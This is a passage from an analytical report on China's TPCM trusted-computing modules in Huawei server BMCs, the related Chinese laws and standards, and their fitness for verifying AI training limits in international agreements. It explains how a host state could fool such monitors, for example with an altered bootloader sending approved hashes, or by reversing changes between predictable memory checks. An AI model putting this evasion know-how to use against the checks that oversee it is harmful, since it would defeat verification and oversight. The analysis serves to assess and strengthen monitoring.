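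The separation is weaker inside the BMC. Huawei divides the chip between a trusted core, which runs the TPCM, and service cores, which do the ordinary management work. The trusted core starts first and has its own firmware. This isolates the TPCM better than running it as another program in the BMC's operating system would, but both kinds of core are on one piece of silicon. The alliance's specification requires the TPCM to have independent hardware resources and to run on a core of the BMC chip, so the alliance evidently considers a separate core independent enough. Huawei's design puts the TCM on a dedicated chip, which separates the cryptography a little further.

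The Kunpeng processor and its TPCM have almost no supply-chain separation. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, both the processor and the BMC chip have built-in roots of trust, with root keys permanently set by fuses. Using different fuses helps if an attacker steals the key to one chip, but not against Huawei, which develops both chips and could change them together. Some of the firmware and security hardware has passed evaluation under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. This is useful evidence about the versions examined, but it doesn't let anyone outside Huawei block later ones.

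Physical access to the board creates another difficulty. Huawei's *Hardware Security* lists threats such as replacing a flash chip, probing the connections between chips, tampering through the upgrade channel, and removing the cover without leaving a trace. Huawei's defences include hiding sensitive connections in the inner layers of the board, disabling debugging ports, and using chip packages that are hard to remove. Huawei claims only that these measures make local attacks harder. They may stop a technician in the server room, but a host state would have its own laboratories and perhaps help from the board's designers.

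None of this need be a serious objection for a Chinese operator worried about malware or foreign suppliers. It may well trust Huawei, and a single responsible supplier makes the system easier to buy and maintain. A verifying state, however, has to consider that the host and the module's maker may be working together. The two systems in a Kunpeng server are physically separate but come from one source, so a report from one about the other gives that state little independent evidence.

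### Why engineers choose the BMC

The BMC is a good place for a monitor because it already starts first, controls the power and checks the state of the other hardware. Engineers who put a TPCM there can use these functions instead of adding new circuits to override the host.

Huawei points out that servers need a BMC anyway, so its version adds no hardware cost, takes up no expansion slot, and requires no changes to the Kunpeng board. The saving applies to servers that already have a BMC chip with a suitable trusted core. Operators of older machines would need at least a new BMC chip or card, if a compatible one existed.

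Placing the protection component in the BMC also lets it keep running while the computing component restarts. A module inside the main processor may be harder to keep running through a restart, depending on how the processor handles resets and power.

### The security record of BMCs

The same powers make a BMC valuable to an attacker. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that BMC firmware runs outside the host operating system's control and has full access to the system's resources. If an attacker takes over the BMC, security software on the host may detect nothing unusual, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the attacker.

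On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw let attackers bypass the login remotely, and AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July for applying the manufacturer's fix or other mitigations, or for stopping use of the product if none were available.

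Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, although researchers had reported others for years. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells firmware security, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the government's listing supports its main point. One entry is weak evidence of how often attackers break into BMCs, because such attacks are hard to detect with the tools most operators use, and the catalogue covers only flaws for which CISA has evidence of exploitation.

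The flaw was in AMI's software and shouldn't be counted against Huawei's product, but it is relevant to the general design. Censys places the weakness in the interface between the host and the BMC, one of the boundaries that the alliance's access rule is supposed to protect. The rule can keep the host out of the protection component only if the code that handles the host's messages is secure.

The alliance's specification also counts the BMC's bootloader, operating system and related software as part of the protection component. The TPCM may be small and carefully written, but this surrounding software has to provide remote administration and many other services. An attacker who broke into that software would already be inside the protection component, and only the divisions inside the BMC chip would separate them from the TPCM.

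Measuring the BMC's software at startup would not have exposed the AMI flaw. The vulnerable software was AMI's genuine release, so its hash would have matched until someone removed that version from the list of approved baseline values.

A dedicated core can limit the damage from an attack if the hardware gives it exclusive control over the most critical functions, such as starting the main processor. Suppose an attacker has taken over the BMC's ordinary management software on the example server. If that software can switch on the main processor by itself, the attacker may be able to bypass the TPCM's check. Requiring a release signal that only the trusted core can send would force the attacker to break into that core as well.

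## Where the module gets its evidence

A TPCM on its own core can still depend on the host for information. If a program in the host's operating system computes the hash of a file and sends it to the module, the module's isolation stops an intruder from tampering with the comparison but doesn't ensure that the hash is correct. A monitor has independent evidence only if it reads the data itself and can find the right data without the host's help. In the Chinese designs, the TPCM meets this standard for the server's firmware but relies much more on the host for everything that starts later.

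### Who computes each hash

The TPCM reads the firmware from the flash chip while the processor is off. Under the Zhongguancun alliance's specification, agents inside the host then collect the key measurement data and send it to the protection component. The firmware's agent helps check the bootloader, and the bootloader's agent helps check the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent in the operating system then helps check applications and supplies data about the running kernel.

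In the specification's sample message, the bootloader sends a hash of the file rather than the file itself, so the module compares a number that the host computed. A manufacturer could instead have the module use its access to the host's memory to read the kernel and compute the hash itself.

Huawei's developers had the host compute the hash. On many Linux servers, a small bootloader named shim starts a larger one named GRUB, which starts the kernel. *add tpcm support with ipmi channel* (jinlun, 2024) is a Huawei developer's change to shim. After loading GRUB into memory, shim uses a hash service in the firmware to compute GRUB's hash and sends the hash to the BMC. Shim then checks for a verdict every 200 milliseconds for about two seconds. If no pass arrives and the operator has turned enforcement on, shim refuses to start GRUB. An earlier change of the same name by t.feng (2023) adds TPCM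 support to GRUB and also relies on the firmware's hash service.

Shim hashes the copy of GRUB that it is about to run, so swapping the file on the disk after the check would not change what runs. But shim also enforces the TPCM's decision, so at this step the TPCM relies on host software both for its evidence and for blocking GRUB. The only mark of origin in the message is a fixed three-byte manufacturer number, which does not prove who sent it. If shim finds no connection to a TPCM, it lets the boot continue. That is sensible for software that also has to run on ordinary servers, but a treaty monitor would need to treat a missing report as a failed check.

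An ordinary TPM gets its evidence in much the same way, as in the boot process that NVIDIA describes for its network switches.

| What the check covers | Who reads it with a TPCM | Who reads it with a TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The TPCM, from the flash chip | Code in the firmware or the processor |
| Shim | Agent in the firmware | Firmware |
| GRUB | Shim | Shim |
| Kernel, before it starts | GRUB | GRUB |
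| Applications | Agent in the operating system | Software in the operating system, if anyone has installed it |
| Kernel, while it runs | Agent in the operating system, though the TPCM could read memory directly | Software in the operating system, if anyone has installed it |

The two designs differ more in how they use a hash, since only the TPCM returns a verdict. China's national standard for the overall architecture, *GB/T 38638-2020* (Standardization Administration of the People's Republic of China, 2020), requires the TPCM to "actively initiate" the measurement of the firmware and the host's system software. A module can initiate a check without reading the data itself, so a design that is "active" in this sense can still take its evidence from the host.

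### An altered kernel and two bootloaders

On the example server, the approved hashes of the firmware, bootloader and operating system kernel are *f*, *b* and *k*. An engineer working for the host state installs an altered kernel, with hash *k′*, that leaves some training jobs out of the log.

If the bootloader is unaltered, it hashes the new kernel and sends the hash, *k′*, to the TPCM. The TPCM finds that *k′* differs from *k* and returns a failure, so the bootloader stops. The host supplied the evidence, but the result is the same as if the TPCM had read the kernel itself.

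Suppose the engineer has also installed an altered bootloader, with hash *b′*, that loads the altered kernel but sends *k*. The TPCM finds a match and returns a pass, and its record of the kernel is the same as it would be after a clean boot.

The earlier checks should prevent this. The firmware's agent hashes the bootloader before it runs and sends *b′*, which doesn't match *b*. To make that agent send a false hash as well, the engineer would have to alter the firmware, which the TPCM reads directly. The altered bootloader can mislead the module about the kernel only if it runs despite failing its own check.

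An operator could allow that just by changing the settings, or by leaving the defaults in place. In the management interface that openUBMC documents, the default response to a failed firmware check is no action, so the server would go on to run the altered bootloader. The record would still contain *b′*, so a careful reader could spot the problem, but the hashes that the machine sent afterwards would be worthless. The interface also lets an operator leave a baseline value empty, in which case it adopts the machine's current hash. This is useful after an update, but if someone has already altered the bootloader, *b′* becomes the approved value.

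A pass for the kernel is therefore evidence only alongside the bootloader's hash, the list of baseline values and the module's settings.

### What the chain of trust guarantees about an agent

The TPCM trusts an agent's report through a series of inferences. It has read the firmware and confirmed that the firmware is the approved version. Approved firmware reports the bootloader's hash accurately, so a matching hash means the bootloader is the approved version too. The approved bootloader then reports the kernel's hash accurately, and so on. Each inference assumes that the approved software reports accurately and that nobody has changed it since it was measured.

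A matching hash can't show that approved software reports truthfully, so someone has to examine each agent before adding it to the list. They also have to examine the kernel, because an agent in the operating system reads files and memory through it, and an altered kernel could give an unaltered agent false data. On openEuler, the company HTTC supplies that agent, so the verifying state would have to understand software from at least two sources.

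The assumption that nobody has changed the software is strongest when the program starts, but a server can run for months without a restart. If an attacker exploits a kernel flaw during that time and rewrites the agent's instructions in memory, the file on disk and its recorded hash stay the same. The agent may then report whatever the attacker wants. Intel describes the same gap in confidential computing (the use of protected environments for sensitive data), where attestation focuses on measurements from boot or launch.

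A longer chain can supply more evidence without removing this dependence. In *可信终端动态运行环境的可信证据收集机制*, Tan, Chen and Zhou (2013) built an evidence-collecting agent for Windows and used the TPM's chain of trust to measure it. The agent gathered information about memory, the processor, network ports, files, security settings and running processes, and the TPM protected the records against later changes. This evidence is far more informative than boot hashes, but all of it passes through the agent, and protected storage can't correct a record that was false when the agent wrote it.

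### Measuring software while it runs

A system can narrow the gap by repeating its measurements. openEuler's *Dynamic Integrity Measurement (DIM)* describes a tool that does this from inside the kernel. The user computes a baseline from a program's file. Once the program is running, DIM hashes its code in memory, compares the hash with the baseline, and stores the hash. At each later check, DIM hashes the code again and logs any difference from the stored hash as tampering. It can also add its results to a TPM register for remote attestation.

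A second part of DIM measures the first, to detect attacks on the measuring code. Both parts run in the same kernel, so an attacker with full control of that kernel could probably interfere with both. DIM works with a TPM and is not a TPCM product, but an agent that measured memory for a TPCM from inside the kernel would have the same weakness.

DIM also can't measure code that a program generates in memory with no corresponding file. It treats some legitimate changes, such as patches to running software, as attacks. Its baseline for the kernel is the first measurement it takes in memory, so the baseline includes any alteration already present. Automatic checks are off by default, and an operator who turns them on can choose any interval from a minute to a year.

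DIM misses a change that an attacker makes and reverses between two checks. How much this matters depends on how often the checks happen and whether the attacker can predict them. Suppose an altered program is in memory for a fraction *p* of the time, and the monitor makes *n* checks at independent random moments. The chance that every check misses it is

(1 − p)^n

If the altered program is present for a tenth of the time, one check has a 90% chance of missing it, but 100 checks have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of all missing it. This is encouraging for a treaty, because hiding a large training run would probably require the alteration to stay in place for days or weeks. But the formula no longer applies if the host can predict each check and restore the clean code in time. An agent inside the host can't easily keep its checks unpredictable, because the host's own kernel runs the agent.

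Processors from the Chinese company Hygon do the measuring outside the main operating system. According to Hygon developer niuyongwen, a security processor inside the main chip watches selected areas of memory, raises an alarm as soon as someone changes them illegally, and keeps a record for later audit or attestation. The host doesn't supply the memory hash, but a driver in its kernel sends the list of memory blocks to protect. The driver can also update, stop or delete a measurement task, using an authorisation code the host software received when it created the task. The evidence is therefore more independent than an agent's report, although the host still chooses what the security processor measures.

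Hygon's developers have used this to protect two tables in the kernel, and chench00 explains in *Support dynamic protection for SCT and IDT by HYGON TDM* that other targets can be added later. The system call table directs requests from programs to the right part of the kernel, and the interrupt descriptor table does the same for hardware signals and errors. Both are sensible places to start because a small change to either can redirect a lot of activity. But an attacker could change the kernel's behaviour without altering either table.

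A TPCM that runs as software in a processor's protected area needs run-time checks of its own. *PDRIMA* (2025) proposes a way to do this for TrustZone, the protected area on many Arm processors. One agent periodically measures the protected area's kernel, its applications and some sensitive system calls, and another sends evidence to a remote verifier. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small hobbyist computer. Both agents are inside the protected area they report on, so the verifier again has to trust part of the system it is checking.

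### Lists of approved programs

Huawei uses its TPCM with an allowlist, which is a list of the programs that a machine may run. openEuler has a version for Linux, where each list covers one software package and records the hashes of the package's executable files and shared libraries. The kernel checks files against these lists, so the check is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the kernel's memory.

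Two states could agree on such a list in advance, but an approved program can do many different things. AI developers write much of their training software in Python, and one approved Python interpreter can run any number of scripts, so a list of only executables and libraries would not distinguish between them. Adding the scripts to the list would help, but an approved script still reads settings and data when it runs, so the same script might train a small model one day and a model above the agreed limit the next.

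### Reading memory from outside

The TPCM could read the host's memory itself instead of relying on host agents for hashes. openEuler describes the TPCM as both monitoring the computing component over a bus and receiving data from an agent. Direct reading would stop an altered agent from simply inventing a hash. It would also make unannounced checks easier, since the host's kernel wouldn't have to run them.

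The TPCM would still have to work out what it was reading. Physical memory is a long row of numbered bytes with no labels. The operating system scatters each program's code and data across it and records their locations in tables that are also in memory. To find a particular training program, the module would need to find those tables and interpret them correctly, but their layout can change between kernel versions. If someone has altered the kernel, the tables may also be unreliable.

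Some parts of memory are much easier to check than others. The kernel's code should stay nearly constant, so the monitor can compare its hash with a known value. A program's working data changes all the time, so it has no single correct hash. To judge that data, the monitor would need rules about which values are acceptable, which are much harder to write than a list of approved files.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2009) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran into the labelling problem while studying computer performance. In *HMTT*, they found that recording memory traffic with hardware was efficient, but that the records usually didn't show which process, function or loop had produced them. They built a system that combined hardware and software to supply that information. This works well for engineers who trust the machine they are studying, but a treaty monitor that took its labels from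 the host's software would lose some of the independence it gained by reading memory directly.

Speed is another difficulty. Xi'an Thermal Power Research Institute's *Dynamic measurement method and system for TPCM double system of memory zero-copy* (2026), a patent application, says that copying memory slows existing TPCM systems. It proposes passing a list of physical addresses instead, so that the system can measure the memory without copying it. The evidence would also improve if the TPCM read those addresses itself. But the host's operating system would most likely build the list, since it decides where everything goes in memory. If the list were incorrect, the TPCM would measure the wrong memory, even if it computed the hash correctly.

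Attackers can get around monitors of this kind, and Stewin warns especially about those that measure only at certain moments. Stewin studied malware on peripheral devices, which can reach the host's memory without going through its operating system. A detector named BARM stopped these attacks in Stewin's experiments with negligible effect on performance. An agent that monitors only the operating system's activity might miss such an attack, so a monitor that can read memory directly is still worth having.

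### Claims from the companies that make the modules

The main claims about how well these products work come from their developers. Huawei says measurement on its Kunpeng servers extends from the BMC to virtual machines (simulated computers inside the server). It also says its system has an "enhanced-level" security certification, but doesn't name the body that issued it. Xia (2021), in *基于TPCM可信根的可信网络连接设计与实现*, writes that the TPCM actively measures the running system and signs a report that other machines can check before connecting. Xia works for HTTC, which supplies the agent for openEuler. Liu and colleagues, who put a TPCM in a solid-state drive, all work for the chip company Xinsheng.

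The claims may still be true, and the developers probably understand the systems better than anyone else. But "actively measures" could mean that the module reads memory itself or that it checks data from an agent, and a verifying state would need to know which. The published code for shim and GRUB is unusually helpful because it shows outsiders exactly what the host sends, though it doesn't show how the TPCM handles that data.

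A convincing independent test would use a production server and alter the bootloader, the kernel and the agent one at a time, both before boot and while the server was running. The testers would report which changes the TPCM caught, how long it took to catch them, and how often it raised false alarms. They should also repeat the test with an operator who tries to help the attacker, as a host state might.

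## State endorsement and domestic control in China

At an industry forum in Beijing in November 2026, Shen traced the strategic importance of trusted computing to the Cybersecurity Law, the national cyberspace strategy and the graded-protection system, according to *第九届可信计算产业发展论坛顺利举行* (2026), a promotional article on the website China.com. The Chinese state supports the general idea. Several laws and regulations favour "trustworthy" products, and a binding rule for the electricity industry directs operators to prefer "trusted verification", which means checking software against approved values, starting from a root of trust. But none of the main texts requires operators to install a TPCM.

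Official backing in China takes four forms, which differ in how binding they are. Laws and government regulations bind everyone they cover. Graded-protection rules set security requirements according to how much harm an attack on a system could do, and the Cybersecurity Law makes the scheme compulsory. Recommended national standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary unless a law, contract or tender makes them compulsory. Industry alliances publish standards that bind only the companies that choose to adopt them.

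### "Trustworthy" products in the law

The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes the Cybersecurity Law as the core of China's legislation in this field. The first amendment since the law's adoption in 2016 came into force on 1 January 2026, with higher fines and a new article on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the amended law as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Article 17 directs national and provincial governments to "promote secure and trustworthy network products and services". The new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research and computing infrastructure, and for stronger security supervision. Neither article mentions a root of trust or a separate module.

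A State Council regulation adds duties for operators of critical information infrastructure, which includes systems in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications whose failure could seriously harm the country. Article 19, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), requires these operators to give priority to "secure and reliable" products. The Chinese phrase, 安全可信, is the same as in Article 17 of the law, though the English wording differs. Its second half, 可信, is also the word for "trusted" in the Chinese name of trusted computing. A Chinese reader can therefore see support for the doctrine in a phrase that reads in English as only a preference for dependable products.

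The phrase 安全可信 is too broad to create a duty to buy a TPCM, since it can also describe a firewall or a database. Article 27 of the regulation also bars inspectors from making an operator buy a particular brand or use a particular supplier.

The state has a more direct way to control what enters these systems. An operator of critical infrastructure needs a government review before buying any product that may affect national security. Under the Cybersecurity Law, an operator that uses such a product without a review risks a fine of up to ten times the purchase price. Thirteen agencies issued the review procedure, *网络安全审查办法* (2021) (*Cybersecurity Review Measures*). The operator must get the supplier to promise not to take illegal control of users' equipment and not to cut off products or support without good reason. These promises address the fear of a hidden off switch, but they have no bearing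 on how to build a root of trust.

### Graded protection and the word "may"

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow the five-level graded-protection system, also translated as "ranked" or "multi-level" protection. CSET explains that a successful attack at Level 2 would not threaten national security, but at Level 3 it could, and at Level 4 the threat could be severe.

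GB/T 22239-2019 sets out the security requirements for Levels 1 to 4. It is labelled a recommended standard, but Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* says that the Ministry of Public Security enforces the scheme through compulsory registration and periodic assessments by licensed testing organisations. Some regulators also write versions for their own industries, as China's securities regulator did in *证券期货业网络安全等级保护基本要求* (2021).

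The national standard has clauses on trusted verification at all four levels. Level 1 covers only the software that loads early, such as the bootloader and system programs. At Level 3, a system may use a root of trust to verify its bootloader, system programs, important settings and applications, with further checks at key points while the applications run. If a check fails, the system raises an alarm and sends a record to a security management centre. Level 4 extends the run-time checks to every stage of an application's execution.

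The clauses on trusted verification in GB/T 22239-2019 permit it but do not require it. Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements, 宜 ("should") for recommendations, and 可 ("may") for permissions. Most of the standard uses 应, but these clauses use 可, presumably because many existing systems had no suitable root of trust. An assessor would therefore have little basis for failing a system just because it lacked one. An appendix on key technologies is firmer and calls for trusted computing in systems at the higher levels, but it describes a general "trusted computing base" rather than a particular module.

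The clauses also require less than a TPCM can do. Suppose the example server is a Level 3 system and an engineer installs the altered bootloader, with hash *b′*. An ordinary TPM would record *b′*, and a program could compare that record with the approved value, raise the alarm and send a report. The server could probably satisfy this part of the clause even though the altered bootloader had run. Graded protection endorses a root of trust, but an operator can comply by using the kind of "passive" system that Shen criticises.

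### A stronger rule for electricity

The strongest official wording is in a rule for the electricity industry, *电力监控系统安全防护规定*, from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. The rule has been in force since January 2025 and covers the computer systems that monitor and control the production and supply of power, from individual substations to the centres that balance the grid.

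Article 13 requires important services in the production control zone, the most protected part of the network, to give priority to trusted verification in order to achieve "security immunity". This wording is very close to Shen's own, which is good evidence that the doctrine has influenced regulators. But a requirement to give priority presumably still lets an operator choose another technology if it has a good reason.

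Article 14 of the power rule makes trusted verification a binding legal requirement in at least one narrow case. When equipment has to communicate with the production control zone over an outside network, such as a public mobile network, the rule requires a buffer zone for the traffic, and trusted verification must protect the program that relays messages through the buffer. However, the rule doesn't name the TPCM or require it to start before the main processor.

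### The standards that name the TPCM

Among these texts, the TPCM appears by name only in the voluntary standards. GB/T 38638-2020 includes it in the architecture for trusted computing, and GB/T 40650-2021 specifies the module. A manufacturer that claims to follow these standards must include a TPCM, but they don't require operators to buy its product.

*GB/T 40650-2021* leaves even the companies that helped draft it free to use other standards. Its drafters include the server maker Inspur, the processor designer Zhaoxin and Alibaba, and both Inspur and Alibaba have used the international TPM standard in their own machines.

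The alliance standard for BMC-based modules, T/ZTCIA 005—2025, is the most specific of the standards and has the least official force. It requires a TPCM that runs on its own core, but only in products that claim to follow the standard.

| Text | Force | Provision on trust or verification | Requires a TPCM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Binding law | Governments promote "secure and trustworthy" products | No |
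| Critical-infrastructure regulation | Binding regulation | Operators give priority to "secure and reliable" products | No |
| Power monitoring rule | Binding in the electricity industry | Important services give priority to trusted verification, and one type of relay must use it | No |
| GB/T 22239-2019 | Recommended in form, enforced through graded protection | Systems "may" verify software from a root of trust | No |
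| GB/T 38638-2020 | Recommended national standard | The TPCM initiates measurement | Only in products that follow it |
| GB/T 40650-2021 | Recommended national standard | Specifies the TPCM's functions, interfaces and protection | Only in products that follow it |
| T/ZTCIA 005—2025 | Industry-alliance standard | Puts the TPCM on a separate BMC core | Only in products that follow it |

The state is still working on these standards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on draft revised national standard* (2026), the national cybersecurity standards committee invited comments between February and April 2026 on a revision of GB/T 36639, which covers trusted computing in servers. The revision will also be a recommended standard if it keeps its GB/T label. A future law or graded-protection rule could make a TPCM compulsory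 by citing one of these standards, which would be much easier than writing a new technical specification.

### What domestic control consists of

Chinese policy documents often call for critical technology to be 自主可控, usually translated as "autonomous and controllable". *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2016) applies the phrase to the trusted computing industry. It calls on the government to create a market for autonomous and controllable products and to set aside money for adapting trusted products in projects that replace foreign technology. It describes such projects in the Communist Party, the government and the military as fully state-funded.

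Zhang and colleagues accept cooperation with foreign IT companies on condition that China inspects the result under its own rules and receives "sufficient information for real control". By this test, a foreign product could be acceptable if Chinese engineers understood it well enough and could control its behaviour, and even a Chinese-made product could fail if its most important functions depended on a foreign company.

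For a security module, domestic control has five parts:

- Whoever designs the module decides what it can do, including anything hidden.
- Whoever approves its algorithms decides which hash and signature methods it uses.
- Whoever installs its keys may be able to keep copies and imitate it.
- Whoever writes its policy and baseline values decides which software passes.
- Whoever receives its reports learns what the machine has been running.

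A country can hold some of these powers without the others. The American company Dell sells servers with a China-specific TPM from the Chinese company NationZ, but the TPM standard is international. Dell's *PowerEdge:CTPM* warns that this module can't support a TPM encryption feature in versions 7.0 and 8.0 of ESXi, a widely used American program for running virtual machines.

### Who controls the module in a Kunpeng server

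In a Kunpeng server with a TPCM, Chinese organisations appear to hold all five powers, but no single one holds them all.

Huawei designs the main processor and the BMC chip that contains the TPCM. On openEuler, the agent in the operating system comes from HTTC, the company promoted in the China.com article. HTTC belongs to China Electronics Corporation, a large state-owned group. A buyer therefore relies on a private company for the hardware and on a state-owned one for part of the software that supplies evidence to that hardware.

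The Chinese government controls the choice of cryptographic algorithms. The Zhongguancun alliance's specification requires cryptographic methods that comply with the national cryptography authorities' rules. In practice, this usually means SM3 for hashes and SM2 for signatures, which are Chinese designs with published specifications. The example server's approved firmware would have different fingerprints under SM3 and an American hash function, but because SM3 is public, a foreign laboratory with a copy of the firmware could compute both.

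It is less clear who controls the keys. The fuses in the processor and BMC chips hold both a public key and a secret one, but Huawei does not say who sets the fuses or whether anyone keeps a copy of the secret key. The public key presumably lets the chip check Huawei's signature on new firmware. If so, whoever holds the matching private key can approve an update that changes what the module does. For a Chinese operator, this may be no worse than trusting any other supplier, but a verifying state would need to know the entire history of both keys, starting with their generation.

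The TCM, which does the TPCM's cryptography, may have a separate key arrangement. Shen and colleagues say that it uses a "double-certificate structure". In the usual Chinese version, a device generates its own signing key, while a central key management office generates the device's encryption key and can keep a copy. If the TCM in a Kunpeng server works this way, the office could read data encrypted with the key it generated but couldn't forge the device's signed reports. This would protect attestation as long as the signing key never left the chip and nobody could load another one.

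The trusted management centre sets the policy and baseline values. The operator normally runs it, perhaps with software from another company. In the electricity industry, though, the power rule requires the grid's dispatch organisation, which balances supply and demand, to approve the technical and security plan for any system that connects to the dispatch network. Dedicated security products, such as the industry's one-way network barriers, must pass tests organised by a committee under the national dispatch centre. The same rule forbids the committee and operators to let key technologies and products spread outside the industry's control.

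The management centre also receives the module's reports. In Shen and colleagues' design for cloud computing, a third party could also receive them. This third party, acceptable to both the cloud company and its customers, would monitor the system and provide "credible and fair services". Their examples are a government department that supervises cloud computing and a testing and certification centre. The doctrine therefore allows for an outside monitor, but Shen and colleagues don't discuss a foreign government in that role.

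Chinese law also affects who else can see a report. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and national security agencies. A rival state would have to assume that the Chinese government could obtain any report or baseline value held by the operator. The law could also make it harder to send reports out of China. Under Article 39, operators of critical infrastructure must store "important data" in China and complete a security assessment before sending it abroad. This duty could apply to a module's reports, depending on how officials classified them.

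### From power stations to AI clusters

Some important systems use trusted computing of the kind Shen advocates, but there is little public evidence of how many machines contain a TPCM.

Shen and colleagues cited two deployments in 2016, in the national system for controlling the power grid and in what the English version of their paper calls "closed-circuit TV (CCTV) systems". That phrase is probably a mistranslation, since "CCTV" is also the abbreviation for China Central Television, the state broadcaster, which fits much better in a list of critical national systems. They say the result met the requirements of Level 4 in the graded-protection scheme.

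People who work for the grid partly confirm the first claim. Gao, Xin and colleagues (2015), in *智能电网调度控制系统安全防护技术及发展*, divide the security of grid control systems into three stages. Engineers first guarded the network boundary, then organised protection by level, and finally moved towards active protection with trusted computing. Several of these researchers worked at the control centre of State Grid, the main grid company, so their account comes from a user of the technology as well as from its promoters. However, they are not entirely independent of the doctrine, because the names Gao Kunlun and Zhao Baohua also appear among the drafters of *GB/T 40650-2021*.

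The 2025 power rule suggests that the third stage is incomplete. If every important system already had trusted verification, regulators would have had little reason to tell operators to prioritize it. The grid is still the most convincing example of official demand for this technology, because a binding rule supports the advocates' claims.

Huawei's Kunpeng servers are better evidence that a company can manufacture the design. But the number of these servers in use would not show how many TPCMs are active, because the servers also support an ordinary TPM and an operator may leave the TPCM's checks off.

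The reports about AI clusters are more recent and less certain. The China.com article says that HTTC has built a system for managing security on AI computing platforms, using Trusted Computing 3.0 and a root of trust in the BMC of Huawei servers that run on its Ascend AI chips. According to the article, leading telecommunications companies and large AI computing centres have already installed and approved the system, but it doesn't name these customers or give the number of servers.

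There are good reasons to discount the article's enthusiasm. It reports that HTTC won two awards at the November forum, but HTTC helped found and now leads the Zhongguancun alliance, which co-hosted the forum. The page also ends with a notice that it is for reference only. The product plausibly exists, though, since Huawei had already put a TPCM in the BMC of its Kunpeng servers. A named AI centre's account of its own installation would be much stronger evidence of deployment.

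HTTC has also led work on an alliance standard, T/ZTCIA 009—2026, for what the article calls trusted-computing "AI all-in-one machines". The article describes it as the first such standard in China, but gives only the title and none of the technical requirements. It is therefore unclear from the article whether a compliant machine needs a TPCM or whether its root of trust has to check the AI chips.

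The module's location is especially important in an AI server because most of the calculations run on accelerators, such as graphics processors, which have their own firmware and memory. A TPCM in the BMC might correctly approve the example server's firmware, bootloader and operating system while an accelerator ran altered firmware. To catch this, the module would have to read the accelerator's firmware itself or rely on a root of trust inside the accelerator.

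### The Chinese standard for AI accelerators

China now has a security standard for AI accelerators themselves. *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), standard T/CSAC 024—2025 from the Cyber Security Association of China, took effect on 28 May 2026. Its drafters included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the chip designer Cambricon and a government-backed standards institute. As an association standard, it is voluntary, but it gives a good idea of what Chinese companies and researchers were willing to agree on.

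The standard defines a hardware root of trust as a physically protected module or component inside the hardware. It starts the chain of trust, protects keys and sensitive data, and provides measurements that others can verify. A module that met this definition could help a monitor outside the chip check the accelerator's firmware, but the standard recommends, rather than requires, the functions that would use such a module.

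A compliant chip must have a unique identifier, a way to close its debugging ports, and protected storage for keys. It must check that firmware updates are intact and come from a genuine source, and it must refuse to revert to an older version. The standard recommends but does not require that the chip use its root of trust to produce an identity certificate, check its firmware at startup, and contain a protected root key.

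Even the recommendation on startup allows a chip whose firmware fails its check either to stop or to raise an alarm. The accompanying test is stricter, since the expected result is that a chip with altered firmware does not start normally. But manufacturers can skip this test, because testing is voluntary for recommended functions.

T/CSAC 024—2025 also gives the Chinese state a role in approving cryptography. A compliant chip's cryptographic functions must meet at least the lowest security level in GM/T 0008—2012, a cryptography-industry standard for security chips, and the manufacturer must show a certificate from the national cryptography authority's testing centre. The rule for AI accelerators resembles the one for BMC-based TPCMs in this respect.

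The standard does not deal directly with remote control or undisclosed functions, such as a circuit that would let the maker shut down the chip. Its closest clause forbids any physical or logical interface that bypasses the chip's security to reach its internal memory. Testers scan the chip for such interfaces and then try to get past the access controls. These tests would probably find a debugging port left open by mistake, but they might easily miss a hidden circuit that did nothing until it received a secret signal.

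The update rules also do not prevent the manufacturer from controlling the chip. They require a check on the source and integrity of new firmware, which a manufacturer would normally do with a digital signature. This keeps out attackers who lack the signing key, but the manufacturer can still sign firmware that adds or removes restrictions. A buyer who trusts the manufacturer may welcome this as a quick way to repair faults, but a state that feared remote shutdown would want control over the signing key or the right to inspect every update.

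### AI chips enter the state's assessments

Government assessments also give the state domestic control through what its agencies buy. On 26 May 2026, two Chinese evaluation centres announced the results of security and reliability assessments for nine AI chips. *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that this was the first time AI chips had their own category in the assessment system, which had previously concentrated on products such as central processors and operating systems.

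The nine chips came from seven Chinese designers: Huawei, Alibaba, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Huawei's entries were the Ascend 310 and 910. All nine passed at Level I, and the centres had announced no AI chips at a higher level. The results are valid for three years.

These assessments matter more to manufacturers than the voluntary accelerator standard does, because they can affect sales. DIGITIMES says that government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure increasingly consult the results when they buy equipment. A designer without an approved chip may therefore lose some of its largest potential customers even if no law bans its products.

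DIGITIMES reports the results but not the tests behind them, and it doesn't connect the results to T/CSAC 024—2025, so the announcement is not evidence that the nine chips contain a hardware root of trust. The companies that helped draft the accelerator standard only partly overlap with those on the May list. Huawei, Alibaba and Iluvatar CoreX are in both groups, but Cambricon helped draft the standard and had no chips on the list. The Level I results show that the state has begun to approve particular AI chips, all Chinese designs, and can do so without requiring the separate monitoring module central to Trusted Computing 3.0.

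## Separate monitoring devices proposed for AI agreements

A TPCM lets a Chinese operator check whether a server is running approved software. An agreement that limits AI training would instead depend on knowing what work the AI chips did and how much. Researchers have proposed several monitoring devices for this. They resemble the TPCM in some ways, but they observe different parts of the machine and are designed for the possibility that its owner will cheat.

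### What the verifying state needs to know

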